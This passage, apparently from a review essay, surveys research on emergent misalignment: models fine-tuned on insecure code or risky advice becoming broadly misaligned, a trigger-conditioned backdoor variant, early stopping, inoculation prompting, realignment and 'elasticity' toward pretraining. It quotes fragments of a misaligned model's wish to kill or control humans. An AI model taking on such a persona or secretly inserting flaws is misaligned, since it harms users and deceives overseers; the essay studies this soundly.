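Neither account fully explains why the model becomes bad in general. It could fit the training data just as well by writing insecure code and staying pleasant on other subjects. Evans points out that nothing in the data rewards the model for staying pleasant, because every example shows the assistant behaving badly. In another experiment, the team trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger, and the model was then misaligned on other subjects only when the trigger was present. That training data included good behaviour as well as bad, and the model learned where the boundary between them was.

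The narrow solution also seems harder to learn. Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found the general solution easier for models to reach, on measures of efficiency and stability. A narrow solution needs both the bad behaviour and a rule for when to use it. If the model already has an internal direction that makes all its advice worse, strengthening that direction is a simpler change. This suggests that earlier training matters, because what counts as a simple change depends on what the model already represents.

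Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, varying the learning rate schedule to look for a narrow solution, meaning a version that learned the advice equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found none with a meaningful advantage, and the apparent differences shrank as they tested on more questions. They studied only one model and one dataset, so other methods could still succeed.

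Schreiber and Goldstein are more optimistic, because in their experiments models learned the task before misalignment appeared. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40, when it was not yet significantly more misaligned than the copy trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early kept at least 90% of the skill and avoided a significant effect on alignment. They conclude that emergent misalignment results from overtraining.

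Evans reports that the probability of misaligned answers began to rise very early and then increased gradually. Both descriptions may be right, because the probability can rise long before the change is large enough to detect in a limited sample of answers. OpenAI's internal measurements support this, since the toxic persona was already more active when 5% of the training data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Stopping training early can reduce the harm, but a clean test result at that point doesn't show that the model's character is unchanged.

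### The same answers with a different request

In the original experiment, training on insecure code did not make the model broadly misaligned if the user had asked for insecure code. Researchers have turned this control into a method called inoculation prompting. They rewrite the training prompts to request the unwanted behaviour and leave the responses unchanged. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Tan and colleagues (2025) used this method to reduce emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. They add that the behaviour remains latent and that targeted prompts can still bring much of it back.

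Marks and colleagues attribute the result to what each example implies about the assistant. Hiding a flaw from a novice suggests malice, whereas supplying flawed code on request suggests only that the assistant follows instructions. To explain the same result, the collapse account would need an extra assumption, such as that bad answers blur the model's idea of an assistant only when nothing in the prompt justifies them.

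Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared how training on the same code would change a model under the two kinds of request. For each example, Giordani calculated the gradient, the direction in which training would move the weights. Gradients from the same kind of request were often similar, while those from different kinds were often unrelated or opposed. The comparison may exaggerate the conflict, because Giordani first subtracted an average gradient from each one. Suppose the gradients for the two requests are $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$. They point in almost the same direction, but subtracting their average, $(10,0)$, leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, which are exactly opposite. If the average covered both datasets, the finding shows that the request affects training, but not that the two kinds of training work against each other overall.

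Under any of these explanations, an auditor can't judge what a dataset will do to a model by reading only the responses.

### How quickly good examples restore the model

A little further training can repair most of a model's misalignment. OpenAI took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 small steps, about 120 examples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead, which had nothing to do with code, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps. On a wider set of tests, however, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps, and the model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

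This result weakens the common argument that alignment must be superficial, with the base model's behaviour underneath, because a little training can undo it. By the same reasoning, emergent misalignment is superficial and the aligned assistant lies underneath, since it took 6,000 examples to misalign GPT-4o and only about 120 to realign it. The ease of a change shows that the two behaviours are close together for training purposes, but not which of them is the model's natural state.

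### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

According to a stronger version of the thin-edit view, further training pulls an aligned model back towards its pretrained behaviour even when the new data doesn't require it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity. They distinguish resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution, from rebound, in which a more thoroughly aligned model returns to that distribution faster. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses elasticity to explain why later fine-tuning can weaken safeguards.

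#### The compression argument

A model that predicts a text well can also compress it well, so Ji and colleagues treat training as learning to compress several datasets at once. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data, and $D_3$ a still smaller set of new data. Write $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ for how poorly the model compresses the first two, with an adjustment that makes them comparable. As the new data grows, both get worse, at rates related by

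$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|},\quad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means that the two sides grow in proportion, up to constant factors. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model would lose its fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast. For Olmo3-7B, that ratio, $k$, would be about 135. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

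The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, but developers train on them in sequence, and recent data can have an influence far out of proportion to its size. If size alone decided the outcome, post-training on less than 1% of the tokens could hardly have produced an assistant. The proof also assumes that response frequencies follow a particular heavy-tailed pattern, an assumption that Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

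#### The experiments

To test resistance, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and saved three checkpoints during training. They then trained later checkpoints on responses from earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on responses from later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. However, the two directions used different target texts, so the earlier checkpoints' responses may have been easier to predict. None of the comparisons tested a return to the pretrained model.

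To test for rebound, they trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, such as writing positive film reviews, and then on fewer examples of the opposite. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster once the negative training began and could end up lower. The decline then levelled off. In further tests, scores fell faster in larger Qwen models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in TinyLlama versions with more pretraining.

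These results show that extra alignment training doesn't always make a behaviour more durable. They don't clearly show a pull towards pretraining, because the negative examples taught the model to write negative reviews. The decline could have levelled off because the model had learned the new task, rather than because it had returned to its pretrained behaviour. Training on neutral text would be a fairer test, since any drift towards the base model would then happen without examples to copy. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test elasticity over the whole course of pretraining and alignment because of the cost.

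Schreiber and Goldstein found a pattern that resembles rebound in larger models. Those that were initially better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60 that persisted after controlling for model size. They note that these models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning in general. A model that starts near the top of the scale also has more room to drop.

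### A return to the base model, or a third place

Giordani makes the most direct case that emergent misalignment is a return to the base model. The study compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the assistant, and the assistant after training on insecure code. It measured the probability each version gave to the words of a harmful answer in which the speaker wishes to kill dangerous humans. The answer became increasingly improbable under the assistant as it went on, while the other two versions gave its words similar, much higher probabilities. After the words "I wish I could", the base model and the insecure-code model spread their predictions over many options, including "control" and "erase", while the assistant's predictions were concentrated on words such as "help".

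Two models can assign similar probabilities to harmful answers and still differ overall. A base model gives some probability to all sorts of speakers, so it assigns a fairly high probability to many harmful sentences but isn't necessarily likely to produce them when someone asks for help. Zhang and colleagues compared pretrained and misaligned models more broadly by having them answer the same questions and scoring how harmless the answers were. The average scores usually differed significantly, both on 1,414 everyday questions and on 320 questions about harmful subjects. The two models' scores had an average correlation of about 0.30 across questions, so one set accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the other. Part of that correlation may come from the questions themselves, since some are likely to get a harmful answer from almost any model.

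Zhang and colleagues could use the base model's activations on a question, before it generated any text, to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in the misaligned model's scores. The original assistant's activations worked about as well. The earlier models therefore help to predict which questions the misaligned model will answer badly, even though its average behaviour differs from the base model's.

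*Alignment Pretraining* provides stronger evidence against the idea that training on bad data simply returns a model to its pretrained state. All four of the study's models became misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, and their answers were comparably extreme. If the bad data had merely uncovered the base model, the model that had learned from documents about well-behaved AI should have remained fairly well behaved. The model whose pretraining data contained little discussion of AI also became misaligned, so the effect doesn't seem to require many stories about evil machines.

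This result is compatible with fine-tuning amplifying characters learned in pretraining, because all four models had still learned from ordinary writing about cruel and dishonest people. Fine-tuning can make such a character dominant even if the base model would rarely have produced it when writing as an AI assistant. The misaligned model would then be a third kind of model, alongside the base model and the aligned assistant, built partly from what the base model learned but usually behaving differently from it. The insecure-code model also fits this description, because its refusals of harmful requests show that it kept part of the assistant's training.

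An auditor can test this for a particular model by training copies of the base model and the assistant on the same narrow data, and other copies of each on matching harmless data. All six versions, including the two originals, should then answer the same questions in a format the base model can follow. If the narrow training has made the assistant misaligned by returning it to the base model, its profile across different kinds of bad behaviour should match that of the original base model. If it instead matches the profile of the base model trained on the narrow data, that data has led both models to similar behaviour, and the original base model is the wrong reference point for describing that behaviour.
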